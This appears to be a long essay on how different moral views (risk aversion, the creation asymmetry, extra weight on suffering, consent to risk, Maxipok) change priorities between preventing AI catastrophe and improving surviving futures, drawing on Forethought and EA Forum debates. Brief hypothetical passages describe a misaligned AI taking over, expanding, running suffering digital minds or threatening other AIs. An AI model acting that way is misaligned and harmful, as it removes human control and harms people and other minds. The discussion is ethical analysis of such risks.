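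Malaria nets and road safety campaigns come close to meeting these conditions, but the AI transition doesn't. Many projects may try to make it go well, but their results all depend on whether humanity survives a transition that happens only once. Risks of extinction also add up over time instead of cancelling out, because extinction ends the series. If a company released a hundred systems, each with an independent 1% chance of killing everyone, the chance of extinction would be about 63%, and the benefits of the successful releases couldn't make up for extinction.

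The averaging argument may apply better to what happens after the transition. Suppose one government will control all of space and has a 10% chance of using it well, and any other outcome is worth nothing. The expected value is 0.1, but squaring the probability gives a risk-weighted value of only 0.01. If a hundred independent groups share space equally and each has a 10% chance of using its part well, the expected value is still 0.1, but the risk-weighted value rises to about 0.083. A cautious person therefore has a strong reason to want power divided, even if dividing it doesn't improve the average outcome. The advantage shrinks if the groups aren't really independent, for example because they all take moral advice from copies of the same AI.

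## Moral views that count harms more than benefits

A risk-averse person dislikes gambles, but she may still think that misery is exactly as bad as happiness is good. Suppose that people will certainly settle a hundred planets, and that ninety-nine will be happy and one will be as miserable as each of the others is happy. Because nothing is uncertain, her risk aversion makes no difference. If each happy planet counts as 1, she values the result at 98. Someone who thinks that misery matters a hundred times as much as happiness values the same result at −1, and would rather leave the planets empty.

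People can count harms more than benefits in at least three ways. They can hold that creating happy people does no good, that suffering outweighs an equal amount of happiness, or that endangering people is worse than failing to help them.

### Creating happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson recalls that the main point of his 1967 paper *Utilitarianism and New Generations* was that utilitarians are committed to making people happy, but not to making happy people. In 1973 he put this as a slogan: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Frick's *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014) defends a more precise version, called the creation asymmetry, on which we have a strong moral reason not to create someone whose life would foreseeably not be worth living, but no moral reason to create someone just because her life would be worth living.

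One argument for counting harms more than benefits is that an act is wrong only if somebody could complain about it. A person created to live in misery can complain, but a person who never exists can't. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Theron Pummer notes that many people find this idea compelling. He adds that a large climate policy would change when people conceive their children, and therefore who exists. The AI transition would do the same. People in a mediocre future couldn't complain that we had failed to bring about a better one, because the better one would have contained different people.

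In one of the previous section's examples, humanity has a 20% chance of extinction, a 72% chance of a mediocre future worth 0.05, a 4% chance of a near-best future worth 1 and a 4% chance of a terrible one worth −1. If everyone counts equally, raising all the surviving futures to full value would gain 0.764. Under the creation asymmetry, the gap between mediocre and near-best futures doesn't matter, as long as lives in both are worth living. Replacing the terrible futures with any of the others still gains 0.04, so the scale of improving surviving futures falls to about a nineteenth.

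Preventing extinction also loses most of its value, because on this view it is no loss if future generations never live. Its remaining value comes from saving people alive now, who would otherwise lose about 330 billion years of life in total if each has 40 years left. But one in twenty of the futures in which humanity survives is terrible. If a year there is as bad as an ordinary year is good, preventing extinction does more harm than good once a terrible future would contain over 6.6 trillion miserable years. A population the size of today's would live through that many in 800 years. So someone who accepts the asymmetry can conclude, much like Pettigrew's cautious donor, that extinction would be better, even if she thinks it wrong to kill anyone to bring it about.

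The best-known objection to the asymmetry is that it seems inconsistent. Suppose a person could have a good life, have a wonderful life, or never exist. If creating her makes the world neither better nor worse, the world without her is exactly as good as the world where her life is good, and exactly as good as the world where her life is wonderful. The two worlds where she exists must then be equally good, but the one where her life is wonderful is clearly better, because she is better off in it.

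A defender of the asymmetry can reply that it concerns what we have reason to do, not which world is better. Frick can make this reply because he states the asymmetry in terms of reasons. But scale measures how much better the world would be, and someone with no duty to create a utopia could still agree that a utopia would be better. On this reading, the asymmetry doesn't remove the benefits of a good AI transition from AI's scale, although it may remove the obligation to pursue them.

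In *Adding Happy People*, Pummer concludes that no defence of the asymmetry succeeds. He thinks we have about as much reason to create trillions of happy lives across the galaxy as we would have to prevent trillions of miserable ones.

### Giving suffering more weight

Someone can agree that happy lives are good and still think that suffering matters more. Suppose a future contains an amount H of happiness, and the amount of suffering is a share s of that. If suffering carries a weight of k, then

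value = H − k × sH = H × (1 − ks)

Suppose suffering counts k times as much as happiness, and s is the ratio of suffering to happiness. The value is then negative when k is more than 1/s. That means k has to be above 100 if suffering is 1% of happiness, and above 10 if it is 10%.

Giving suffering 100 times the weight of happiness is hard to accept within one life. It would mean that a life with a hundred good days for every equally intense bad one was no better than nothing. A person can accept her own bad days for the sake of her good ones, but someone in constant misery gains nothing from the happiness of strangers. It is therefore more plausible to weigh happiness and suffering equally within a life, and to give suffering extra weight when it falls on one person and the happiness goes to another.

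The value of s depends on how intense the suffering is, as well as how many people suffer. If one person in a hundred lives in constant misery and the rest are happy, s is about 1% if the misery is as intense as the happiness, and about 10% if it is ten times as intense. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi suggest that pain can be much stronger than joy in humans because of how we evolved. An animal can lose all its chances of having offspring within minutes but can't improve them nearly as much in that time, so evolution made danger feel worse than success feels good. Beings with a different origin might feel joys at least as great as our worst pains.

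Terrible futures can matter much more than the suffering in good ones. Suppose the mediocre and near-best futures in the running example contain no suffering. Expected happiness is then 0.076 and expected suffering is 0.04, so s is 53%, and a k above 1.9 is enough to make surviving worse than extinction on average. The table shows the gain from moving one percentage point of probability between futures, leaving out the effects on people alive today.

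| From | To | Equal weight | Creation asymmetry | Suffering counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Usual mix of surviving futures | 0.00045 | −0.0005 | −0.00055 |
| Mediocre | Near-best | 0.0095 | 0 | 0.0095 |
| Terrible | Mediocre | 0.0105 | 0.01 | 0.0305 |

Someone who gives suffering three times as much weight as happiness still values utopia as much as anyone else does. But she has a stronger reason to work on preventing terrible futures first, if that is as easy as making utopia more likely.

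Some people think that no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, which makes k infinite for the worst pain. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* objects that MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* doesn't discuss this view, although our priorities depend on whether it is true. If it is, any future that contains extreme suffering is worse than an empty one, however happy everyone else is.

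### Priorities for people who focus on the downside

A view is "downside-focused" if, given the facts, it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely. Whether a view is downside-focused depends partly on what people can achieve. A person who weighs happiness and suffering equally could have a downside-focused view if she thought utopia was out of reach and terrible futures were easy to prevent. Someone who gives suffering a little extra weight could still focus on the upside if she thought utopia was likely and easy to promote.

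Downside-focused people don't put utopia first because other futures could contain far more suffering. Suppose there is a 10% chance that life continues on Earth much as it is now, and a 10% chance that people or machines spread suffering through space, creating a million times as much as exists on Earth today. Turning every future of the first kind into a paradise would end the suffering on one planet. Cutting the chance of the second kind from 10% to 9% would prevent 100,000 times as much suffering in expectation.

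By the same reasoning, human extinction and AI takeover should be judged separately, though they are often treated alike. A pandemic that killed everyone would leave space empty, but a misaligned AI would probably keep expanding. It might run vast numbers of digital minds as workers or in simulations of history, and would have no reason to care if they suffered. It might also threaten or fight other AI systems. Suppose that 10% of futures after an AI takeover would be terrible, compared with 5% under human control and none after extinction. If only the terrible futures counted, preventing one percentage point of takeover risk would help, by lowering the chance of a terrible future by 0.05 percentage points, while preventing one point of extinction risk would do harm, by raising that chance by the same amount.

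This makes alignment research look good to people who focus on suffering, but an AI that almost has the right goals could do more harm than one with random goals. If its designers wanted it to create as many happy minds as possible but misunderstood happiness, it might fill space with miserable ones. It might also faithfully follow its designers' values when those values left out some kinds of mind that can suffer. If such near misses raised the share of human-controlled futures that are terrible from 5% to above 10%, preventing takeover would do harm on these figures.

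Preventing nuclear war or a pandemic may also help more than the example suggests, because survivors would probably rebuild. If they rebuilt in 85% of cases and then had a 6% chance of a terrible future, the overall chance of one would be 5.1%, slightly more than the 5% without the disaster. Prevention could raise or lower that chance, since nobody knows whether a second civilisation would treat suffering beings better or worse than ours.

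People who weigh happiness and suffering equally agree with downside-focused people about preventing terrible futures, but disagree with them about futures that are mostly good. The first group would welcome a future in which 99% of people live wonderful lives and 1% live in misery, whereas a strongly downside-focused person might prefer that it never happened. Both would support curing the misery of the 1%. Those who weigh happiness and suffering equally can also argue that utopias are more likely than hells, because people try to create good things much more often than bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi expect some future people to try to maximise the good, and far fewer to try to maximise the bad. But factory farming shows that people can cause immense suffering without wanting it.

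Downside-focused people also have practical reasons not to oppose work on human survival. Most people strongly want humanity to continue, and a group that worked against this would lose other people's cooperation on everything else. Anyone unsure about ethics has reason to choose projects that look good on both views, such as making it less likely that conflict between AI systems leads to threats of mass suffering.

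### Imposing a risk on other people

The views discussed so far change only how outcomes are valued. Some people instead think that what we do to others matters more than what we fail to do for them. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it starts to lift. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, and they refuse. Häggström thinks heads of AI companies have an even greater duty of restraint, because they risk billions of lives, don't know the odds and have asked almost nobody.

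The first nuclear test, in 1945, is a precedent for risking everyone's lives without asking them. Before the test, physicists on the Manhattan Project studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. In their 1946 report, written after the test, they called this very unlikely but said that more work was highly desirable.

Häggström doesn't demand zero risk, since even crossing a street could start a chain of events that ends in disaster. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of AI-caused extinction that a person would accept, and put his own at 2%. He reasoned that AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström gives no figure of his own, but warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because the risks add up.

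We can model the duty not to endanger people by counting the years of life that a launch destroys c times as much as the years it adds. On Bostrom's assumptions, a successful launch adds 1,360 years to a person's life and a failed one destroys 40, so launching now is better than never launching if (1 − x) × 1,360 is more than c × x × 40, where x is the risk of failure. The last column instead assumes that people would live 120 more years after a successful launch.

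| Weight on years destroyed (c) | Highest acceptable risk, 1,400 years left after success | Highest acceptable risk, 120 years left after success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 67% |
| 10 | 77% | 17% |
| 100 | 25% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 0.2% |

Even if destroying a year of life were 100 times as bad as failing to add one, a one-in-four chance of killing everyone would be acceptable if the benefits were as large as Bostrom supposes. Most people who object to the gamble presumably do so because they think nobody may take such a risk with other people's lives without permission, however large the benefit.

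Permission is hard to define when a decision affects everyone. Häggström concedes that if every person on Earth had a veto, no large project could go ahead. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that anything less than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because people can't opt out without one. Häggström therefore asks for collective, democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. The losing side would still be exposed to a risk it had rejected, and young children and future generations would have no vote.

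In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that there is no safe option, because everyone will die anyway if nobody builds superintelligence. Delaying it would leave people to die, just as a company that withholds a cure leaves people to die of the disease. If we give equal weight to deaths from a launch and deaths from delay, we should choose whichever path leads to fewer deaths.

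This reply is strong against the claim that refusing to build AI harms nobody, but weaker against the view that a duty not to kill is stricter than a duty to rescue. A surgeon may not kill a healthy person and use his organs to save two patients, even though both will otherwise die. Waiting for the public's permission is also different from refusing permanently.

The distinction between harming and failing to help is less clear when a government bans AI. A company that chooses not to build AI withholds a benefit, but a ban stops other people from obtaining one. A dying patient who would accept the risk from AI could say that the ban harms her. But her willingness doesn't settle the matter, because launching AI would also endanger people who had refused the risk.

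A duty not to endanger people limits what someone may do about a problem, so it doesn't have to change how large the problem is. Someone who accepts the duty can agree that a successful AI transition would be worth a great deal and still reject a reckless way of pursuing it. If she also thinks that deaths caused by people make the world worse than natural deaths do, then on her view preventing an AI catastrophe is larger in scale than preventing an equally deadly asteroid strike.

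### Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

Bostrom's Maxipok rule is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without existential catastrophe. Bostrom didn't base the rule on any extra weight for harms, though it can seem a natural choice for people who put avoiding harm first. The rule also ignores differences among outcomes that avoid existential catastrophe, and among those that don't.

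Suppose that mediocre futures count as OK in the running example. Under maxipok, turning a mediocre future into a near-best one then has no value. Neither does turning a terrible future into a painless extinction, since both are catastrophes, although someone who gives suffering triple weight would value moving one percentage point of probability from the first to the second at 0.03. Maxipok also implies that people should prevent extinction even if they think that futures in which humanity survives would be bad on average.

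In *Beyond Existential Risk*, after objecting to Maxipok on the basis of middling futures, MacAskill and Assadi consider a defence on which value has an upper limit that most surviving futures would nearly reach. Harms seem to have no such limit. They imagine a future in which the whole solar system supports beings in excruciating pain. Someone could leave this future alone, or create a technology that would either make the hell ten times larger or bring a painless end before it began. If the larger hell is ten times as bad, she should take the gamble only if the chance of the painless end is above 90%. The paper gives the condition as a chance below 10%, apparently confusing the chance of the painless end with that of the larger hell.

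If a common-sense utopia is already close to the upper limit of value, but bad futures keep getting worse as they spread to more stars, even a one in 10²² chance of the worst feasible future would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Promoting extinction might then be one of the best things to do, contrary to Maxipok.

A commenter on the EA Forum post *Against Maxipok* defends the rule. The commenter thinks that most events which would lock in a worse future, and whose effects we can predict, would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could have had. The commenter counts these events as existential catastrophes, so under Maxipok we should already try to prevent them. The commenter accepts that there are exceptions, such as dividing the universe equally between a civilisation that will use it well and one that won't.

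Maxipok's recommendations change if the threshold for catastrophe moves. If a future worth 0.05 counts as a catastrophe, the chance of an OK outcome in the example drops from 76% to 4%. Maxipok then fully counts the benefit of turning mediocre futures into near-best ones, but only by treating a mediocre future of modestly happy people as no better than extinction.

MacAskill and Assadi would replace the rule with a focus on "grand challenges", meaning events where people's decisions could raise or lower the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least one part in a thousand. This definition works poorly for someone who thinks happiness and suffering nearly cancel out, because if the expected value is close to zero, almost any decision would change it by more than a thousandth.

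The table shows what people with each view would count. "Benefits brought sooner" includes cures, whose value to living people depends on how many of them would die because of a delay.

| View | Catastrophe avoided | Better futures | Benefits brought sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms and benefits weigh the same, and all future people count | Yes, if surviving futures are good on average | Yes, including both fewer terrible futures and more near-best ones | Yes, but they are tiny beside the long-run future |
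| Creation asymmetry | Deaths of people alive now, but not the loss of future generations | Only fewer miserable lives | Yes, for people alive now |
| Extra weight on suffering | Less, and preventing extinction may even count as a harm, though preventing AI takeover may not | Yes, but preventing terrible futures usually comes first | Mainly relief from present suffering |
| No imposing grave risks without consent | Yes, especially catastrophes that people cause | Yes, but they can't justify the risk | Yes, but they can't justify the risk |
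| Maxipok | Yes, with every catastrophe counted alike | Only if poor futures count as catastrophes | Only if speed lowers the risk of catastrophe |

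## Whether counting the upside changes priorities

People who agree that better futures count may still work on the same things as before. Priorities also depend on neglectedness and solvability, which could cancel a difference in scale.

In Forethought's *Supplement*, the paper in which MacAskill and Trammell derive the S × F formula, they estimate all three factors. They compare "flourishing" work, which raises the value of surviving futures, with work on survival. They think the flourishing problem has about 100 times the scale and is 10 to 100 times more neglected, but is also 10 to 100 times less tractable, which is their word for solvability. Multiplying the three gives the good that an extra worker does on flourishing, relative to survival:

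| | 10 times less tractable | 100 times less tractable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times more neglected | 100 | 10 |
| 100 times more neglected | 1,000 | 100 |

Even in the least favourable case, work on flourishing is ten times better than work on survival. MacAskill and Trammell say that neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel out, which leaves the factor of 100 from scale. Yet they conclude only that flourishing is "at least in the same ballpark of priority" as survival, and that personal fit will often decide which one a person should work on.

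### From a hundredfold lead to a rough tie

They don't explain why a factor of 100 becomes a rough tie, but there are several reasons to be cautious about that factor. The numbers are guesses. They call tractability the least certain of the three, and say that if the case for flourishing fails, tractability is probably why. The scale ratio is also uncertain. Averaging Forethought's gains instead of its ratios lowered it to about 12, which reduces the least favourable case in the table from 10 to 1.2.

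Diminishing returns are another reason. The framework assumes that each doubling of effort solves the same share of a problem, so the thousandth worker adds much less than the tenth. The best way to divide workers between two problems is then in proportion to scale multiplied by tractability. On Forethought's figures, flourishing should have between one and ten times as many workers as survival, but it now has between a hundredth and a tenth as many. An extra worker could therefore do much more good on flourishing today, even if the ideal division were equal. In that least favourable case, the advantage would disappear once the field had grown tenfold.

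The field is also so unformed, according to MacAskill and Trammell, that contributing is often difficult. They think the most important work now is basic research and founding organisations, which would make the area more tractable. They advise many people to build up skills or savings until there are more openings. A high average for the whole field is little help to someone who can't find a good project in it.

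If flourishing has 12 times the scale of survival and is 10 times more neglected, it would have to be more than 120 times less tractable for survival to be the higher priority. With Forethought's scale ratio and the top of its range for neglectedness, it would have to be more than 10,000 times less tractable. Those are big differences, but tractability can be zero. If nobody can predictably improve the long-run future, the larger scale of flourishing doesn't help.

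### Keeping the units and the definition fixed

The multiplication works only if scale and tractability use the same units. In the running example, S is 0.8 and F is 0.1. Suppose doubling the effort on survival would remove 1% of the risk of catastrophe, and doubling the effort on flourishing would close 0.1% of the gap between F and 1. Flourishing is then ten times less tractable by share of the problem solved, but only 2.2 times less tractable by percentage points gained, because S rises by 0.2 points and F by 0.09.

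| Unit for scale | Scale of flourishing relative to survival | Unit for tractability | Tractability of flourishing relative to survival | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of problem | 36 | Share of problem | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| Percentage point | 8 | Percentage point | 0.45 | 3.6 |
| Share of problem | 36 | Percentage point | 0.45 | 16.2 |
| Percentage point | 8 | Share of problem | 0.1 | 0.8 |

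The first two rows agree, as they should. In the third row, mixing the units makes flourishing look 4.5 times better than it is, and in the fourth it makes survival look like the better choice.

Forethought's factor of 100 compares equal shares of each problem, but Forethought doesn't give a unit for its tractability estimate. If that estimate means that a percentage point of F is 10 to 100 times harder to gain than a percentage point of S, the scale ratio should also be per percentage point. For the middle of Forethought's three pairs of estimates, that ratio is 19, compared with 361 for equal shares.

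The problem also has to be defined the same way when estimating its scale and its neglectedness. The scale of flourishing includes things like fairer government, which most political movements already work on, so counting only the few people who study digital minds or space law makes flourishing look more neglected than it is.

Forethought points out that a crowded area can contain neglected parts. Many people oppose autocracy, for example, but very few work on preventing military coups that use AI. In its career guide, 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people research AI alignment and control, but only tens focus directly on stopping people from using AI to concentrate power. That ratio fits Forethought's range of 10 to 100. But preventing power grabs would deliver only part of the gain from perfect flourishing. If it closed 5% of the gap between F and 1, its scale would be 1.8 times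 that of survival, compared with 36 times for closing the whole gap.

Forethought also expects the difference in neglectedness to grow, because most people don't want to die. American officials value preventing a death at $10 million. At that rate, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. MacAskill and Trammell don't expect anyone to spend that much, but they think warning signs will prompt some of this spending. They see no similar demand for putting distant galaxies to their best use. If they are right, some of today's work on survival will get done later anyway, provided that governments react in time.

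### Whether anyone can do it

A participant in the EA Forum's 2025 debate on this subject asked for an example of work done 20 years ago, specifically to benefit the far future, that still matters today. The participant doubted that anyone could predict technology and politics well enough for such work to succeed.

MacAskill and Trammell reply that they expect effort to make work on flourishing tractable, as it did for work on AI takeover. They remember when the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were almost the only places to work on takeover, and when they themselves were very sceptical that the work could succeed. Dozens of organisations now work on it.

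This is a good reply to the claim that a speculative field can't grow. It is weaker evidence that the work succeeds, since a field can gain organisations without reducing the problem. 80,000 Hours admits that progress on AI risk is much harder to measure than progress on global health, so the lack of proven results counts against both kinds of work. Survival work has the advantage that people generally agree on what it should prevent.

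People working on flourishing may also make the future worse. If a project has a 55% chance of raising F by a certain amount and a 45% chance of lowering it by the same amount, its expected value is a tenth of what it would be if success were certain. One participant in the 2025 debate pointed out that visions of the future that seemed fine a century ago would probably look bad to us now.

Survival work may also be less tractable than it looks. Nobody knows how high the yearly risk of catastrophe is, and MacAskill and Trammell note that people are most likely to prevent a catastrophe in worlds where the risk is high. In those worlds, another catastrophe may soon follow. If humanity faced two independent dangers this century, each with a 50% chance of ending civilisation, eliminating one would leave only a 50% chance of survival.

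Forethought proposes that people begin with small, present-day versions of the future problems, as AI safety researchers do when they develop techniques on current models. It gives three examples:

- People could study how AI affects public reasoning now, before everyone relies on it for advice.
- They could decide which values to give current AI systems, before choosing the values of a superintelligence.
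- They could help settle who owns the minerals on asteroids, which might set a precedent for how countries divide the stars.

The second and third count for little unless the early choices last.

### Too late or too early

AI safety and AI governance took many years to develop. If superintelligence arrives before work on flourishing matures, that work may achieve nothing. MacAskill and Trammell think work in the most neglected areas looks better if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is at least three years away. When 80,000 Hours changed its strategy in 2025, it thought AGI by 2030 was plausible.

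We can include this by multiplying the value of slow work by the chance that there is enough time for it. A tenfold lead would remain if that chance were one in two, but not if it were one in 20. Some of the work is faster. For example, someone at an AI company could, within months, change how its next model treats moral questions. 80,000 Hours also describes the present as a window of opportunity before governments settle the laws and norms for AGI, which is a reason to start soon.

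The opposite worry is that it is too early to work on these problems, because later people with superintelligent advisers will understand them far better. Forethought agrees that this often greatly reduces the value of working now. But it thinks the expected value can still be very high after a 90% reduction, because some decisions will come early and work done now can affect when and how people use AI advice.

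This objection is one of Forethought's reasons for rating flourishing as less tractable, so someone who accepts its estimate that flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable shouldn't take off another 90% for the same reason. The objection also applies to survival work, since many alignment researchers hope to use today's AI systems to make the next generation safe. It applies more strongly to flourishing work because people can sometimes correct their mistakes later if humanity survives. How much more strongly depends on which decisions become permanent before good advice is available.

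### The debates on the EA Forum

The EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (17 to 23 March 2025) asked whether it was better to work on reducing the chance of our extinction or on increasing the value of futures in which we survive. Readers marked how strongly they agreed or disagreed that extinction work was better, and many explained their votes. The organisers asked them to consider where the next talented person or funder would do the most good, so tractability counted as well as scale.

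The votes are hard to interpret because people disagreed about the meaning of "extinction". The organisers defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life from Earth, including AI. If an AI killed every human and then built its own civilisation, that might therefore not count as extinction. Some voters ignored this definition, and others voted for better futures because of it. One voter put the chance of total extinction this century at much less than 1%.

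In the running example, catastrophe has a 20% chance. Suppose AI takeover accounts for 19 of those 20 percentage points and total extinction for the other one. Preventing all the takeovers would gain 0.019, and preventing extinction only 0.001. Preventing takeovers counts as improving futures in which "we" survive under the organisers' definition, but as raising the chance of survival under Forethought's formula. So two people could agree that preventing AI takeover was the most valuable work available and still vote on opposite sides.

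Many who favoured extinction work doubted that anyone could do much to make the future better. One EA Forum participant noticed that people kept asking what they could do to improve it, and David Manheim wrote a post on whether increasing the value of futures was tractable. Others argued that if humanity survived, it would have time to work out the rest. One voter who made this argument also acknowledged the reply that superintelligence might lock in humanity's values in the same few years in which it threatened extinction.

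The organisers also held a written discussion, the *Existential Choices Symposium*, with MacAskill and four other guests. They suggested asking whether any work on the value of the future has as much support across moral views as preventing extinction. One reader worried that some of this work is a contest, because if utilitarians secure 5% more of the universe, other people have 5% less. That is a fair criticism of efforts to win resources for one set of values, but it applies much less to helping people avoid mistakes they would later regret.

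Several voters weren't confident that the future would be good if humanity survived, especially for animals and digital minds, so they preferred to improve that future before making survival more likely. Others thought that most people already want to avoid extinction, while few are trying to reach a much better future.

The forum user jackva objected to holding the debate at all, arguing that settling the question would change little because few projects predictably help only to prevent extinction or only to secure AI's benefits. The user also argued that publicly weighing extinction against missed benefits could make the people doing it seem out of touch. The first objection is strong for alignment research, which helps with both goals, but weaker for pandemic prevention or rules about space, which mostly help with one.

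The forum returned to the subject for its Better Futures week in April 2026. By then, readers who had asked what anyone could do were able to judge the proposals in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*.

### How organisations count

80,000 Hours now ranks three problems as most pressing and nearly tied: losing control of advanced AI, people using AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics. The list doesn't include obtaining the cheaper energy and medicines that 80,000 Hours expects from AI. Great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change rank lower.

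The ranking still counts some of the upside, but as risk. 80,000 Hours treats a permanently worse future as an existential risk, so its list covers lasting dictatorships, which Forethought's formula would put under F. 80,000 Hours also thinks the right person could have even more impact working on emerging issues than on its top three. These issues include the moral status of digital minds, AI tools for governance and "gradual disempowerment", in which economic competition pushes human interests aside even though AI systems do what their users intend.

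Its 2025 strategy is broader than its ranking. 80,000 Hours said it would judge new projects by how much they helped AI go better, not by how closely they related to AI, but its concrete aims were mainly to explain the risks and match people with jobs that reduce them. Some readers regretted that it would do little new research on careers in other fields, and 80,000 Hours called the change in strategy a bet that might fail.

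Large funders may count less of the upside. MacAskill and Trammell say that the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, would not want to fund many areas of work on flourishing, unlike work on AI takeover and pandemic risk. This is their description, not the foundation's stated aim. If they are right, private donors can do an unusual amount of good by funding good projects on flourishing, since a large foundation would probably have funded a good project on AI takeover anyway.

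### What moves and what doesn't

Suppose one project raises survival by 0.1 percentage points. In the running example, it is worth 0.0001. Another raises F by 0.1 points and has a one in eight chance of lasting, so it is also worth 0.0001. Someone who counts only averted catastrophes gives the second project no value at all. Counting better futures would change the order of some kinds of work but not others:

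- Choosing the values of AI systems moves up, because it can improve surviving futures even if it does little to prevent a takeover.
- Rules for dividing space and protections for digital minds also move up, from almost nothing. How far depends on the chance that they would last.
- Preventing AI-enabled power grabs moves up for anyone who previously counted only extinction. It hardly moves for 80,000 Hours, which already has it near the top.
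- Alignment and control research stays near the top. It raises survival, and people who can't control their AI systems will struggle to carry out any plan for a better future.
- Preventing engineered pandemics keeps all of its value, but may fall below some flourishing work, because it does little to improve surviving futures.
- Speeding up medical AI stays low if all future people count, but could move up for someone who counts only people alive today.

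Personal fit can outweigh many of these changes. MacAskill and Trammell think flourishing work suits generalist researchers who are comfortable in unsettled fields and take unusual ethical ideas seriously. They think many others would do more good through established work on existential risk. A security engineer who would be 20 times as useful protecting AI systems as writing about digital minds should stay in security unless an average worker would do more than 20 times as much good on digital minds as on security. 80,000 Hours similarly prefers an excellent opportunity on a second-tier problem to a mediocre one on a top problem.
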